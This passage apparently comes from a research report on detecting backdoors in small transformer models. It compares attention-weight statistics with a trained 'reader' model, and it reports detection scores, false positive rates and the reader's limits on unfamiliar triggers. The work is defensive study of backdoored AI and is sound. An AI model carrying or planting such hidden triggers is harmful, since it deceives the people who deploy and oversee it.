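The first row comes from the mixed test, so it differs from the separate result of 0.93. The hand-made statistic measures the attention weights that a first-position trigger mainly uses, and it fails when the backdoor is weak or doesn't rely on those weights. A simpler statistic, the overall size of the weights, scored 0.595 on weak backdoors but below 0.5 on the other three kinds. The trained reader is more robust to these changes, but it also does worst when the trigger bypasses those attention weights. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor, not its mechanism.

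Their test also covers only single-token triggers in very small models. At the setting that catches 94% of first-position backdoors, the reader wrongly flags 20% of clean transformers. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, only about 5% of flagged models would have one.

Starting from the version of Qwen that had learned to multiply by weights raised the detection score for first-position triggers from 0.889 to 0.974 but lowered the score for the mixture from 0.81 to 0.73. Learning to carry out a transformer's computations step by step made the reader worse at recognising the unfamiliar backdoors, and the reader that recognised them best had never learned to do those computations.
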